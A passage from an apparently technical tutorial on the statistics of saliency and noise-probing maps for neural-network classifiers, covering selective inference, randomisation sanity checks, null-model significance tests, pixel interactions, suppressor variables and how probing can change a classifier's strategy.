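Selective inference uses all the data both to choose the region and to test it, and adjusts the null distribution to account for the choice. The researcher compares the observed result only with outcomes that would have led to the same choice of region.

In the 784-pixel noise map, lowering the average of the 16 chosen pixels lowers each of them by the same amount, if the differences among them and the values of the other 768 pixels are held fixed. The choice of region changes when the lowest of the 16 drops below the highest of the other 768. The gap between these two pixels averages only about 0.026 in a noise map, or about 0.10 after dividing by 1/4, as in the naive test. An average with a naive z-score below about 9.5 would therefore have led to a different region.

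The correct null distribution is a normal distribution with everything below 9.5 cut off, called a truncated normal distribution. If $Q(u)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{Q(9.6)}{Q(9.5)}\approx 0.38 .$$

The naive z-score of 9.6 is no longer significant, but a real patch still is. After 1,000 queries, the average patch pixel has a z-score of 6.3, and the lowest z-score among the 16 patch pixels is typically about 1.4 above that of the highest irrelevant pixel. The cut-off is then near 19.6 and the observed value near 25, so the p-value is effectively zero.

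When the signal is weaker, the chosen region usually includes some noise pixels and the gap at its edge is small, so the test has little power. The table compares the methods in the patch example, where the researcher runs 100 queries and takes the 16 highest pixels as the region.

| Method | Total queries | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the region, then run 100 fresh queries | 200 | 90% |
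| Permutation test that repeats the selection | 100 | 75% |
| Choose on 50 queries and test on the other 50 | 100 | 40% |
| Selective inference | 100 | 10% |

Selective inference is therefore a poor choice for a map made by probing a classifier, at least when the region is just the brightest pixels. Researchers developed it for neural networks to test a region that a network has marked in a single image, a case the other methods do not handle well.

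### A test for one image

*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2021) first applied the method to networks that divide an image into an object and a background. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) extended it to saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by its apparent contribution to the network's output for that image. Miwa and colleagues used class activation mapping (CAM), which calculates the scores from the network's internal activity and the weights of its final layer.

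The test compares a brain scan with a reference scan from a healthy person. It models each scan as an unknown true signal plus Gaussian noise, with $X=s+\varepsilon$ for the scan being tested and $X^{\text{ref}}=s^{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference. The noise is independent between pixels and has a known standard deviation $\sigma$.

1. Compute the saliency map and take all pixels with a score at or above a threshold $\tau$. These $k$ pixels are the salient region $M$.
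2. State the null hypothesis that the true signal has the same average over $M$ in both scans:

$$H_0:\quad \frac1k\sum_{i\in M}s_i=\frac1k\sum_{i\in M}s_i^{\text{ref}} .$$

3. Compute the test statistic $T$, the average of $X$ over $M$ minus the average of $X^{\text{ref}}$ over $M$. If $M$ were fixed in advance, $T$ would be normal under the null hypothesis, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$.
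4. Hold everything in the two scans fixed except $T$. The possible scans then form a line. Increasing $T$ by one unit brightens the region by half a unit in the patient's scan and darkens it by half a unit in the reference scan.
5. Find the set $\mathcal Z$ of all values of $T$ at which the network would mark exactly the same region.
6. Cut the normal distribution down to $\mathcal Z$ and calculate the p-value,

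$$p=P\big(|Z|\ge|T_{\text{obs}}|\;\big|\;Z\in\mathcal Z\big),$$

where $Z$ has the normal distribution from step 3.

When the null hypothesis is true, this p-value is below 5% in exactly 5% of the cases in which the network marks that region. This holds for every region the network might mark, so it also holds overall.

### Searching along the line

Step 5 is the hard step because the line contains infinitely many possible scans, and the network could mark a different region in each. The search is possible for many networks because they are piecewise linear. Their units typically pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every number in the network, including every CAM score, changes at a constant rate along the line.

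The algorithm starts far out on the line, for instance 20 standard deviations below zero. It finds where the next unit will switch, then solves a linear equation for each pixel to find any point before that switch where the pixel's score crosses $\tau$. It repeats this for each stretch between switches until it reaches the other end of the line. The set $\mathcal Z$ contains all the intervals where the marked region matches the observed one. The number of possible combinations of unit states grows exponentially with the size of the network, but Duy and colleagues found that the number of stretches along the line grew almost linearly in practice.

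A quicker version uses only the stretch that contains the observed scan. This in effect also conditions on every unit staying in its observed state, which researchers call over-conditioning. The test remains valid but loses power. Suppose the observed z-score is 5 and the network would mark the same region at any value above 2. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.00001. If one unit switches at 4.8 and another at 5.5, the over-conditioned test uses only the values between them, and the p-value rises to 0.35.

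The full search can be slow because the algorithm has to run the network at each stretch. In 2023, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the p-value that are available at any point in the search, so the algorithm can stop once both are on the same side of 5%. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package that computes selective p-values for regions from CAM, anomaly detection and segmentation, so users don't have to derive the inequalities for each network.

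Vision transformers, which use attention scores to weigh the parts of an image against one another, are not piecewise linear. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks the attention scores at closely spaced points along the line, with smaller steps where a score is close to the threshold. The null hypothesis is that the average signal is the same inside and outside the attention region, so the test needs no reference image.

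### False-positive rates and power

Miwa and colleagues checked their tests on simulated images of pure noise, where every significant region is a false positive. They used 1,000 images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The naive test, which treats the region as fixed, had a false positive rate above the nominal 5%, while the selective test, the over-conditioned test and a Bonferroni correction did not. With signals added to the images, the selective test had the highest power and Bonferroni the lowest.

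The Bonferroni correction performs poorly because it has to account for every region the network could have marked. An image of 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions, or about $10^{77}$, so a region needs a z-score of nearly 19 to be significant. Testing single pixels requires a much milder correction because there are only 256 tests.

Duy and colleagues also report rates for a dataset of real brain scans, 939 with tumours and 941 without. The selective test was significant for 5.7% of the tumour-free scans in which the network had marked a region, and for 68.3% of those with tumours. A permutation test was significant for 64.0% of the tumour-free scans. It repeated the selection, but on copies of each scan with the pixels shuffled. Neighbouring pixels in a brain scan usually belong to the same tissue, so a shuffled scan is a poor model of a healthy one, which probably explains the high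 rate.

In the vision transformer experiments, the permutation test and the naive test both failed to control the false-positive rate. The selective test and the Bonferroni correction both controlled it, but the selective test had much higher power. For one tumour-free scan, the naive p-value was close to zero and the selective p-value was 0.80.

All these tests assume Gaussian noise with known variances and correlations. Duy and colleagues tried three other noise distributions, one of them strongly skewed, and also estimated the variance from the data. The false-positive rate stayed close to its nominal level. This suggests that the tests tolerate moderate departures from the assumption, but the experiments did not cover the structured artefacts of a real scanner. According to a 2023 poster from RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre involved in this work, power is low or the computation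 is heavy for some problems.

### Graph networks and brain recordings

In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks whose input is a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) rather than an image. Saliency scores ranged from 0 to 1, and they marked nodes scoring above 0.7 as salient and those at or below 0.3 as non-salient. The null hypothesis is that the true signal has the same average in both groups.

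On simulated graphs of up to 256 nodes, the naive test again produced too many false positives. The selective test kept its false-positive rate to 5% and had the highest power. The Bonferroni correction had a false-positive rate of almost zero because it accounts for all $3^n$ ways to label $n$ nodes as salient, non-salient or neither.

The researchers then used recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from 55 people watching a rapid series of pictures. Some pictures evoke a known shift in voltage and others evoke little or none. They turned each one-second recording into a graph of 280 nodes, one for each of 28 sensors in each of ten time windows. In the examples they show, the naive p-value was small for both kinds of recording, while the selective p-value was small only for the recording with the voltage shift. When they modified the data to make the null hypothesis true, the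 selective test kept its nominal false-positive rate.

Nishino and colleagues note that larger networks and datasets take longer to search, and that graph transformers contain operations that are hard to approximate with piecewise-linear functions.

### A test of the image, not of the classifier

The null hypothesis in all these tests is about the signal in the input. In the brain scan example, the null hypothesis is that the marked region is equally bright, on average, in the patient's scan and in the reference. The network affects the calculation only through the choice of region. If the region is brighter than in the reference, the p-value can be small even if removing the bright patch would not change the network's answer.

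The null hypothesis can also be true when the network does rely on the region. Suppose a network recognises a category only by checking whether the left half of a patch is brighter than the right half. The patch may still have the same average brightness as in the reference image, which makes the null hypothesis true. Miwa and colleagues offer a second version of their test, whose null hypothesis is that the two images have the same signal at every pixel of the region. This version can detect the difference between the halves, but it is still a comparison of two images.

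Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) present their p-values as evidence about how a vision transformer makes decisions, but the guarantee they prove does not support this. Duy and colleagues say their own test is valid regardless of how the network was trained, and Nishino and colleagues say the same of theirs. This makes the false-positive rate dependable, but even a network that had learned nothing would give valid p-values.

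The case for the test is strongest in medicine. A network used to detect tumours will sometimes highlight part of a healthy brain, and a naive test will nearly always find that part significant. A doctor mainly needs to know whether the scan shows something unusual there, and the selective p-value is evidence about that if the noise model is reasonable. But if the reference is one healthy person's scan, a significant difference is not in itself a sign of a tumour, because healthy brains also differ in their anatomy.

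To find out whether the network used the region, researchers need a different experiment in which they alter the region and record whether the output changes.

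## Comparing the map with maps from untrained classifiers

A permutation test can show that a classifier's output depends on a pixel, but an untrained classifier's output also depends on its pixels. Suppose a researcher gives all 784 pixels of the running example random Gaussian weights and does no training. After 1,000 queries, the map has at least one pixel above the corrected threshold of 3.83 about 80% of the time. After 100,000 queries, about a third of the pixels pass. Hardly any of these are false positives, because the output does depend on those pixels.

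To find out whether a map reflects what a classifier learned, researchers compare it with maps from null models. A null model has the same architecture as the trained classifier, but has random weights or was trained on shuffled labels.

### Choosing a null model

| Null model | What a clear difference from the trained classifier's map shows |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The map depends on training, not only on the architecture and the input |
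| Upper layers random, lower layers kept | The map depends on what the upper layers learned |
| One layer random | The map depends on what that layer learned |
| Trained on shuffled labels | The map depends on the real relationship between images and labels |
| Trained on another task with the same images | The map depends on this task in particular |

Networks with random weights take the least computation because they need no training. But training can change the map through effects that have little to do with the task, such as making the network's weights larger. Networks trained on shuffled labels control for these effects because they go through the same training on the same images. Each of these null models needs its own training run.

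Randomising only some of the layers helps to show which layers give the map its structure, but the results are harder to interpret because the other layers keep their trained weights.

### The first sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed these comparisons for methods that compute a map from a network's internals. The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score for a category changes as each pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network.

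SmoothGrad is closely related to input-space probing. Suppose the researcher adds Gaussian noise $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to a base image $b$ and records the category's score $f$ instead of the label. Then

$$E\big[x_j\,f(b+x)\big]=\sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(b+x)\right].$$

The left side is the expected map value at pixel $j$, and the right side is the average gradient there times a constant. With enough queries, the two methods produce the same map, so tests of SmoothGrad are directly relevant to noise maps.

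Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and computed new maps after each stage. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the experiments on small networks trained on images of digits and clothes. They compared the maps using rank correlations, with and without the signs of the map values, and two measures of visual similarity.

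The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random, and neither did the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Two other methods, which multiply the gradient by the image in some form, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but it fell to zero almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs.

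In the shuffled-label comparison, the networks were trained until their outputs matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Even so, guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

A network that has learned nothing useful can produce a convincing map for two reasons. The first applies to methods that multiply the gradient by the image. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product is zero outside the digit, whatever the gradient is.

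The other reason is convolution. A simple network might apply one 3-by-3 filter across an image, replace negative values with zero, and sum the results. Each pixel then feeds into the nine units around it, and the gradient at the pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which involves no classifier.

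The same thing can happen in a map made by adding noise to a photograph. The architecture can leave a pattern even though pure noise has no edges to outline. In a network without padding, a 3-by-3 filter covers a corner pixel in one position and a middle pixel in nine, so the map of an untrained network may fade towards the border.

### Objections to the checks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a high similarity between the trained and randomised maps can have causes other than the method ignoring what the network learned. They also argue that a low similarity is not always a good sign.

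They began with two kinds of test that give contradictory results. Guided backpropagation does badly when researchers randomise the network, but does well when they blur the parts of the image that its map marks as most important and measure how far the network's score falls. On the blurring test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a category's score back through the network layer by layer, clearly beat the gradient methods.

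Part of the explanation is that the randomisation check rewards noise. A common measure of visual similarity, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods.

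Input-space maps have the same problem when there are few queries. In the running example, two maps of the same classifier have an expected correlation of 0.07 with 100 queries each, so a researcher who repeated the map without randomising the classifier would conclude that it had passed. The remedy is to divide the correlation between the trained and randomised maps by the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations. With 1,000 queries, where the test-retest correlation is 0.44, a measured correlation of 0.22 corresponds to 0.50 without sampling noise.

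The other part of the explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a correct map must be blank there both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. Features such as a face and a hat stayed prominent in the maps, while a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant.

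Areas that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, random weights give the smaller activations the larger positive total at most about 3% of the time.

Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated strongly with the original scores. Because the network had changed little, a correct map should have stayed similar.

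They still accept that randomising a network should affect its maps, and recommend the check as a yes-or-no test of whether there is an effect, not as a way to rank methods. They also suggest leaving out pixels that the lower layers do not respond to and anything that passes through a skip connection, but concede that these refinements have to fit each architecture. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows their advice to limit the check's role, using it only to complement other measures.

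The result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks of the same architecture trained on images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to recognise one or the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a map of edges and a map of learned features may both fall on that object, so the comparison is less likely to distinguish them.

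*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a more recent response, compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats attribution as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the input, and measures how much these paths differ between the trained and the randomised network. The paths changed sharply from the first randomised layer on. But when every layer of a vision transformer was randomised, one method's maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the originals. The problem therefore lies in the step from paths to pixels. Knowing this does not help someone who sees only the map, and the paper counts the result as a failure at the level of the map.

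The objections about surviving layers apply to a map made by input-space probing only if the researcher keeps some of the layers, but the objection about noise always applies.

### Turning the comparison into a test

A similarity score has no natural threshold, so it is hard to judge how much similarity is too much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test instead. The researcher chooses a statistic that measures the strength of the finding, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the procedure on $B$ null models. The p-value has the same formula as in a permutation test, with null models in place of shuffles.

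Twenty null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05 (1/21 is 0.048), but only if the trained network beats all of them. If one null model matches it, the p-value is 0.095. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

The paper tries the test on three findings about language models. These findings concern a different kind of probe, a small model that predicts some property of a text from the network's internal activations. These examples don't test input maps, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the baseline.

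The first experiment used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 film reviews. At each layer, a linear probe predicted whether a review was positive and did much better than random guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared these probes with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer, although their advantage grew in the later layers. The probes therefore could not establish that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

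In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT gave significant results when compared with 100 random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with always guessing the most common answer. The word representations that enter the network already contain much of this information, and random layers preserve it. Guessing is a poor baseline here because comparing against it attributes to the network information that was already in its input.

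The third experiment used place names and Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of each place. The null models kept the trained word representations but had random weights in the layers above. Before the first of those layers, the probe already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. This share fell to about 38% by the last layer in the null models and rose slightly in the trained network. In the final layers, the trained network's result was about 25 standard deviations above that of the null models, so the network had learned something about geography beyond what the word representations contained. If the null models had also used random word representations, the test could not have separated what the layers added from what the word representations already contained.

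### Running the test on an input map

The procedure also applies to input-space probing. Before probing, the researcher chooses the statistic, base images, noise, number of queries and any smoothing. They then probe the trained classifier and every null model in the same way and compute the statistic from each resulting map.

If the researcher picked a region from the trained classifier's map, they have to use the same rule to pick a region from each null model's map. An untrained network may assign every image to one category, so no map can be computed. The researcher can either move the decision threshold until the null model's response rate matches the trained classifier's, or record a continuous score for every classifier. Scores from trained and untrained networks can differ greatly in scale, so the second option needs a statistic that does not depend on the map's scale.

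Suppose we test the claim that the classifier in the running example learned to use the 16-pixel patch, with the average map value over the patch as the statistic. After 1,000 queries, this average is about 0.20 for the trained classifier. For linear classifiers with random weights, it centres on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the trained classifier is about 19 standard deviations above the null models' mean.

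More queries reduce the sampling noise but not the real differences between untrained classifiers, whose standard deviation would still be 0.007 with unlimited queries. If another classifier's map had an average value of 0.005 over the patch, that average would be more than 60 standard deviations above zero in a permutation test after ten million queries. But it would not be evidence of learning, because about a quarter of untrained classifiers have an average at least as large.

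The statistic must be one that learning would change. This rules out candidates such as the norm of the map, on which infoVal depends. The norm has the same expected value for every linear classifier with balanced outputs, trained or not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that for attribution methods the statistic could be the correlation between map values and the measured effects of changing the input. This correlation is a good measure of whether a map describes its classifier correctly, but a poor test of whether the classifier has learned anything, because an untrained linear classifier's map predicts the effects of brightening pixels just as well as a trained one's. After 1,000 queries, the expected correlation is about 0.67 for both.

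To test the claim that the classifier relies on a few pixels, the statistic could be the share of the map's sum of squares that comes from the 16 strongest pixels. In the running example, this share is about 46% for the trained classifier and 15% for an untrained one. This statistic would not detect a classifier that had learned to use every pixel equally.

Another option is to use the maps as templates to classify test digits, as Borji and Lin did, and take their accuracy as the statistic. Templates from untrained networks are a better baseline than chance for showing that the maps contain something learned.

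The number of null models also limits any correction for multiple tests. With one map for each of ten digits, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.005, which needs at least 199 null models. Probing 199 models with 1,000 queries each would take just over three minutes at 1,000 images a second, but if the models are networks trained on shuffled labels, they would also need 199 training runs. Recording only the largest statistic across the ten maps from each null model, after putting the maps on a common scale, removes the need for Bonferroni, and 20 null models are again enough in principle.

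### Recent results on images

Researchers still report similarity scores more often than tests of this kind, and the results vary with the method and the measure. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. They then randomised it from the output layer back and compared the new maps with the originals on 40 images of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlations.

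| Randomised layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| The above and the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| The above and the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomizing the output layer removes the learned connection between what the network detects in a leaf and the name of a disease. The SmoothGrad maps stayed much the same after this change, so they can't mainly show that connection. They changed once the middle blocks were random too, so they do depend on learned weights. But some of that learning may have nothing to do with leaves, because the network started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

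Binder and colleagues' objections apply here because the lower layers were intact in the first rows. Saini and Manikandan also used absolute gradients, which removes the signs that changed fastest in the original experiments. The values of 0.75 and 0.81 may therefore make SmoothGrad look less sensitive to learning than it is.

The check also affects how to read Saini and Manikandan's other results. The brightest pixel of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. As they point out, diseased spots have strong colour and texture contrasts, so a method that responds to contrast would find them even if the network had learned nothing about disease. Measuring the same rate with a random network would show how much of the 62% comes from contrast alone.

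Two other 2026 papers show that the result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a vision transformer kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure by that measure, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE, a method that probes the network with random masks much as bubbles do, also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 while its ranking of the patches deteriorated.

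Cosine similarity does not subtract the average, so any two maps with large positive averages score as similar. The bubbles map $B_j$ is an extreme case. If a classifier gets 75% of queries right, two unrelated maps of pure noise have values close to 0.75 everywhere, and their cosine similarity is about 0.999. Subtracting each map's average first gives the ordinary correlation, which is near zero for the same maps.

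*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests a method that searches for a mask keeping just enough of an image to preserve the network's output. The masks can look like the output of an edge detector, so it is worth checking whether they depend on training. On 100 photographs, the masks from the trained network and those from a fully random one had an average correlation of 0.28, and the areas they selected overlapped by only 4%. The masks evidently depend on training, but to judge how strongly, we would need to know how well two masks from the same trained network agree.

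### Necessary but not sufficient

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, says that passing the randomisation checks is necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. Both claims need careful interpretation.

A map must pass the checks to support the claim that it reflects what the classifier learned from its training data, but a map that fails may still describe the classifier accurately. For example, if a classifier crops the border off every image before processing it, its map should be blank at the border with or without training. The map of an untrained classifier can also correctly show which pixels affect its output.

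The checks are not sufficient because a map can depend on training and still be wrong. Suppose a programming error shifts every map five pixels to the right. The correlation between the trained and randomised maps would be almost unchanged, and so would any statistic that ignores position, such as the share of the map in its strongest pixels. The map would pass as easily as before, although it would mark the wrong pixels. The similarity scores have the same weakness, since a map of noise gets the best score despite being the least informative.

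Even a correct map that passes this comparison shows only that training changed which pixels matter. Several rules can fit the same map, so the 16-pixel patch would pass whether the classifier sums the pixels or takes a majority vote.

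## Why a significant map does not establish a decision strategy

A classifier's decision strategy is the rule by which it turns features into an output, including how the features combine and when each one counts. A feature map shows only each pixel's average association with the output, and very different rules can produce the same averages. A map can therefore mislead people about the rule even if it is significant after correction for multiple tests, repeatable with new noise, and clearly different from the maps of untrained classifiers.

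### Pixels that matter only in combination

Suppose a classifier multiplies the noise at two pixels and returns the sign of the product, $y=\operatorname{sign}(x_1x_2)$. The output is $+1$ when both pixels are bright or both are dark, and $-1$ otherwise. These two pixels decide everything, and reversing the sign of either one always reverses the output. The map value at the first pixel is the average of

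$$y\,x_1=|x_1|\,\operatorname{sign}(x_2).$$

This average is zero because $x_2$ is negative as often as it is positive, and the average for the second pixel is also zero. Neither more queries nor a different test of single pixels would help. The output is $+1$ on half of the queries whatever the value of $x_1$, so the null hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the noise at the first pixel is true.

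Such a rule can be simple. In the 784-pixel example, the classifier might return $+1$ when the left and right halves of the 16-pixel patch are both brighter than average or both darker. This would be a sensible way to detect a uniform patch of any shade, but the expected map would be zero at every pixel.

A researcher who suspects an interaction can average the product $y\,x_i\,x_j$ for every pair of pixels. For the two-pixel rule, the expected value is $2/\pi$, or 0.64, which gives a z-score of 20 after 1,000 queries. But testing all 306,936 pairs of the 784 pixels raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.83 to 5.11. The patch rule is harder to find because its effect is spread over 64 pairs, each with an expected z-score of 2.5 after 1,000 queries and 8.0 after 10,000. Searching for interactions among three pixels would mean testing 80 million combinations.

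Neuroscientists have the same problem with neurons that respond to several features. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, describe a neuron whose response can be any function of a few weighted sums of the input. Averaging the noise that precedes a response, as a classification image does, can recover only one of these sums, but comparing covariance matrices can recover several. The researcher subtracts the covariance matrix of all the inputs from that of the inputs that produced a response, then counts the nonzero eigenvalues of the difference to get the number of relevant sums. The patch rule has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.64 and −0.64, one for the brightness of the whole patch and the other for the contrast between its halves. Both are distinguishable from sampling noise with 10,000 queries, but not with 1,000.

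Sharpee and colleagues warn that the average and the covariance method can be rigorously interpreted only when the inputs are Gaussian. For natural images and sounds, they instead search for the weighted sums of the inputs that carry the most information about the response. None of these methods determines the decision rule, because they find the relevant sums but not how the classifier combines them. They do let the researcher plot the output against two numbers instead of 784.

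### Two rules with the same map

We now compare two classifiers that take three pixels. One returns $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+x_2)$. The other returns the sign of $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and the sign of $x_2$ otherwise.

| | Map value at pixels 1 and 2 | Map value at pixel 3 | Outputs that change if pixel 3 changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding rule | 0.56 | 0 | None |
| Switching rule | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |

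The maps differ only in scale, although the rules give different outputs on a quarter of all queries. Reversing the sign of any one pixel changes half of the switching rule's outputs, so pixel 3 has as much influence on that rule as pixel 1 or pixel 2. Its map value is zero because its sign only determines which of the other two pixels sets the output, without making either output more likely.

The scale of the map also does not show which strategy a person used. A person who adds the two pixels will have a map value of 0.40 if their internal noise is as variable as the sum. Using the map as a template, with equal weights on the two pixels, would then predict 75% of this person's answers, the same percentage as for the switching rule.

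For a classifier, however, the researcher can rule out internal noise by repeating some queries. A classifier that computes a fixed function always gives the same answer to a repeated query, whereas the noisy person would do so only two thirds of the time. If the map predicts only 75% of a fixed classifier's outputs on new queries, and there were enough queries to make sampling error negligible, the map must leave out something in the rule that accounts for the other 25%. Sampling error can be large even when the rule is purely additive. In the 784-pixel example, a map from 1,000 queries predicts only about 73% of the summing classifier's outputs, and a map from 10,000 predicts about 89%.

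This check shows that something is missing but does not identify it. Averaging products of pairs would reveal pixel 3 here, because $y\,x_1x_3$ averages 0.32 and $y\,x_2x_3$ averages −0.32, while both averages are zero for the adding rule. A switch that depended on several pixels at once would be much harder to find.

### A pixel that only cancels noise

Even when the map describes the classifier correctly, a pixel the classifier uses may carry no information about the category on its own. Suppose the lighting varies between photographs. The brightness of one pixel is $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is $+1$ for one category and $-1$ for the other, and $d$ is the effect of the lighting, with a standard deviation of 2. The brightness of a background pixel depends only on the lighting, so $x_2=d$. A classifier would be right 69% of the time using $x_1$ alone, and half the time, which is chance, using $x_2$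 alone. But a classifier that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right, because $x_1-x_2=s$.

If a researcher probes this classifier with independent noise, the map values are 0.56 and −0.56. The two pixels are equally prominent, so someone who reads the map as a guide to the category will conclude that the background differs between the two categories. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

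Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over an unaffected region to remove noise. An explanation may highlight both regions. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the real data. In the lighting example, this gives

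$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the background pixel drops out.

The 2025 paper extends this idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from an explanation such as LIME, a form of input-space probing that randomly hides parts of one input and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. PatternLocal then takes the training examples near that input and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. Features that do not vary with that output get a value near zero, even if the linear model gives them a large weight.

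A three-variable example shows how suppressors affect a non-linear rule. The inputs are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the category is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which removes $d$ from both factors. Its derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is almost never zero, so any method that approximates the classifier by a linear one will mark the suppressor $x_3$ as important. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, the related method KernelSHAP and the plain gradient all gave $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

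Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images of block shapes in noise, where they knew which pixels belonged to the shapes, and on brain scans with artificial lesions. When the noise is smooth, a network can estimate the noise covering a shape from the background next to it, so background pixels become suppressors. PatternLocal consistently produced fewer false positives than the other methods.

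Whether these are false positives depends on the question. In the epilepsy example, a doctor trying to locate the seizures should ignore the noise sensor, but an engineer checking what could break the model should look at it, because the predictions will get worse if it fails. An ordinary probing map is what the engineer needs, and PatternLocal is closer to what the doctor needs.

### When the probe changes the behaviour

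A map describes how the classifier treats perturbed inputs, which may not be how it treats ordinary ones. For example, a face classifier might use the left eye whenever it is visible, use the right eye only when the left is hidden, and guess when both are hidden. On whole faces it would never use the right eye. If a researcher uses bubbles that reveal each eye independently on half of the queries, the answer is correct whenever the right eye is visible, because the classifier uses either that eye or the left one. The same is true of the left eye, so both have a bubbles value of 1.00, against an overall accuracy of 0.875. After 1,000 queries each eye has a z-score of about 12, and the map does not show which one the classifier uses on whole faces.

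Murray and Gold made this argument about human observers. They also proved that bubbles recover less of a linear observer's template than additive noise does, so a researcher can calculate a linear observer's bubbles map from its classification image, but not the reverse. They considered the change of strategy a more serious problem than this loss of information.

They demonstrated this with Kanizsa squares, which consist of four discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that the wedges suggest the corners of a square that isn't drawn. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the observer reports which. In a control condition, all the wedges point the same way and no square appears. Gold, Murray and two colleagues had run both conditions with additive noise in 2000. When observers saw the illusory square, they used one or two of its vertical sides, including the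 empty stretch between the discs. When they saw no square, all three observers used a single disc, and five more observers later did the same.

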